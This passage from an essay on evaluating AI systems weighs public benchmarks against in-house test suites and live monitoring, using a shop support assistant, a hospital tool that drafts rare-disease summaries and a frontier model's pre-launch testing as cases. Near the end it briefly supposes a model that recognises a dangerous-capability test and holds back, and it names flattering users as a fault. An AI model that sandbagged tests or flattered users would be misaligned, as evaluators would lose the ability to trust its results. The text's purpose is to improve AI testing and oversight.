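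Outsiders must be able to repeat the tests used for public claims and regulation, which they can't do with a private suite. A regulator also needs to treat companies alike. If every company chose its own cases and graders, the one with the easiest suite would look the safest. Legally required monitoring after release provides further evidence, but it doesn't show whether the system was fit to release.

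Some failures are too dangerous to discover in live traffic, so teams need to test for them before release, but in-house test suites often cover them poorly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that their tests mainly checked basic functions and rarely covered deliberate attacks, edge-case inputs, or failures that develop over several tool calls. A shared benchmark can supply cases that a small team wouldn't think of, though the team still has to add cases for dangers specific to its product.

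### A busy support assistant

The shop's assistant meets all five conditions for most of its work. It handles 2,000 conversations a day, software can check the refunds, staff can correct most mistakes, and the support team can label 200 conversations a month. When the shop decides whether to release a new prompt, its own test suite and live scores should outweigh any public benchmark.

Public benchmarks still help when the shop considers a new model, mainly because they save engineering time. Grading one model on the full suite costs between $24 and $120 by the earlier estimate, so the shop could afford to test ten models. But a quick test with the old model's prompt may be unfair to the new models. In the survey Marshall reports, 70% of respondents whose companies had replaced a model said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering work. The shop should therefore use public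 scores to pick two or three candidates, adapt the prompt to each, and choose among them using its own cases.

A few requests don't meet the condition about harm. Suppose a customer asks whether a heated blanket with a scorched cable is safe to use. If the assistant says yes, the blanket could start a house fire, and a refund wouldn't undo the damage. The shop should test each release on a set of such cases, block it if it fails any of them, and automatically send live conversations about burns or electric shocks to staff. Live sampling isn't enough for these cases because it would miss 95% of the conversations.

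### A low-volume medical tool

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft 40 treatment summaries a week for patients with rare diseases. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall in acceptable summaries from 95% to 90% takes about 432 summaries per version, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Collecting that many would take almost 11 weeks, during which the hospital would produce about 22 additional unacceptable summaries and the supplier might replace the model.

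Rare errors are even harder to rule out. If the hospital checked all 2,080 summaries in a year and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700, or three a year. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study, who worked on a healthcare speech system, said that a single wrong word could negate an entire clinical report. For example, wrongly adding "no" before "known penicillin allergy" could lead to a patient's death, and wrongly leaving it out might deprive a patient of the best antibiotic.

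The hospital therefore can't base its decision to release this tool on continuous evaluation. It needs to test the tool beforehand on cases written by physicians, including dangerous cases and cases with important information missing from the notes. A medical benchmark can help the hospital choose which models to test, but no public score shows whether a model can summarise these particular diseases.

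After release, a physician should approve every summary before anyone acts on it. This is feasible at 40 summaries a week, and it lets physicians catch errors before they cause harm. It also makes a model-based grader less useful, because the grader would save the physicians little reading. At most, the grader could flag passages that deserve a second look.

Approvals are imperfect labels, however, because a physician who reads a fluent draft may not notice what it omits. For a small random sample, the physician could write a summary from the notes before reading the model's draft, then compare the two. If these comparisons reveal omissions that physicians miss during routine approval, the hospital's approval rate overstates the tool's quality.

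Hospitals could also combine their results. Fifteen similar clinics would produce 600 summaries a week, enough to detect the 5-point fall in about five days. They would have to use the same version of the tool and the same grading criteria, which would make the combined evaluation a shared test. Combining results would also hide a problem that affected only one clinic, so each clinic would still need to review its own cases.

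### A frontier model before launch

A developer about to release its most capable model has no live traffic from that model. It can replay conversations from its previous model, as OpenAI does, but people will use the new model for tasks that the previous model couldn't do. Replays can also miss new faults that occur in fewer than about three in 100,000 replies. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

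Late detection can also be intolerable here. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back instructions that have already helped someone make a weapon. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies others have downloaded. The decision also affects more than one product, since thousands of companies may build on the model, each with its own harness and users.

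The developer therefore has to look for dangerous abilities before launch, and outside experts should run some of the tests. Shared tests let outsiders compare the model with earlier ones whose effects they already know. A model that completes a hard task in virology or hacking has that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better harness or a more persistent user, or it might have recognised the test and held back. A low score on a fixed benchmark therefore isn't enough to declare the model safe, and testers also need to adapt their attacks to the model's responses.

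A gradual launch then lets continuous evaluation begin while fewer people use the new model. If the developer sends 1% of those 100 million daily replies through it, a fault that occurs in three of every 100,000 replies will appear about 30 times a day. Suppose a grader recognises all 30 but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless replies. It will flag about 1,030 replies, and staff will read about 34 for each real case they find. That is a reasonable amount of work to catch a model that flatters its users, but if the fault is giving help with a biological weapon, finding the first real case may be too late to prevent harm.
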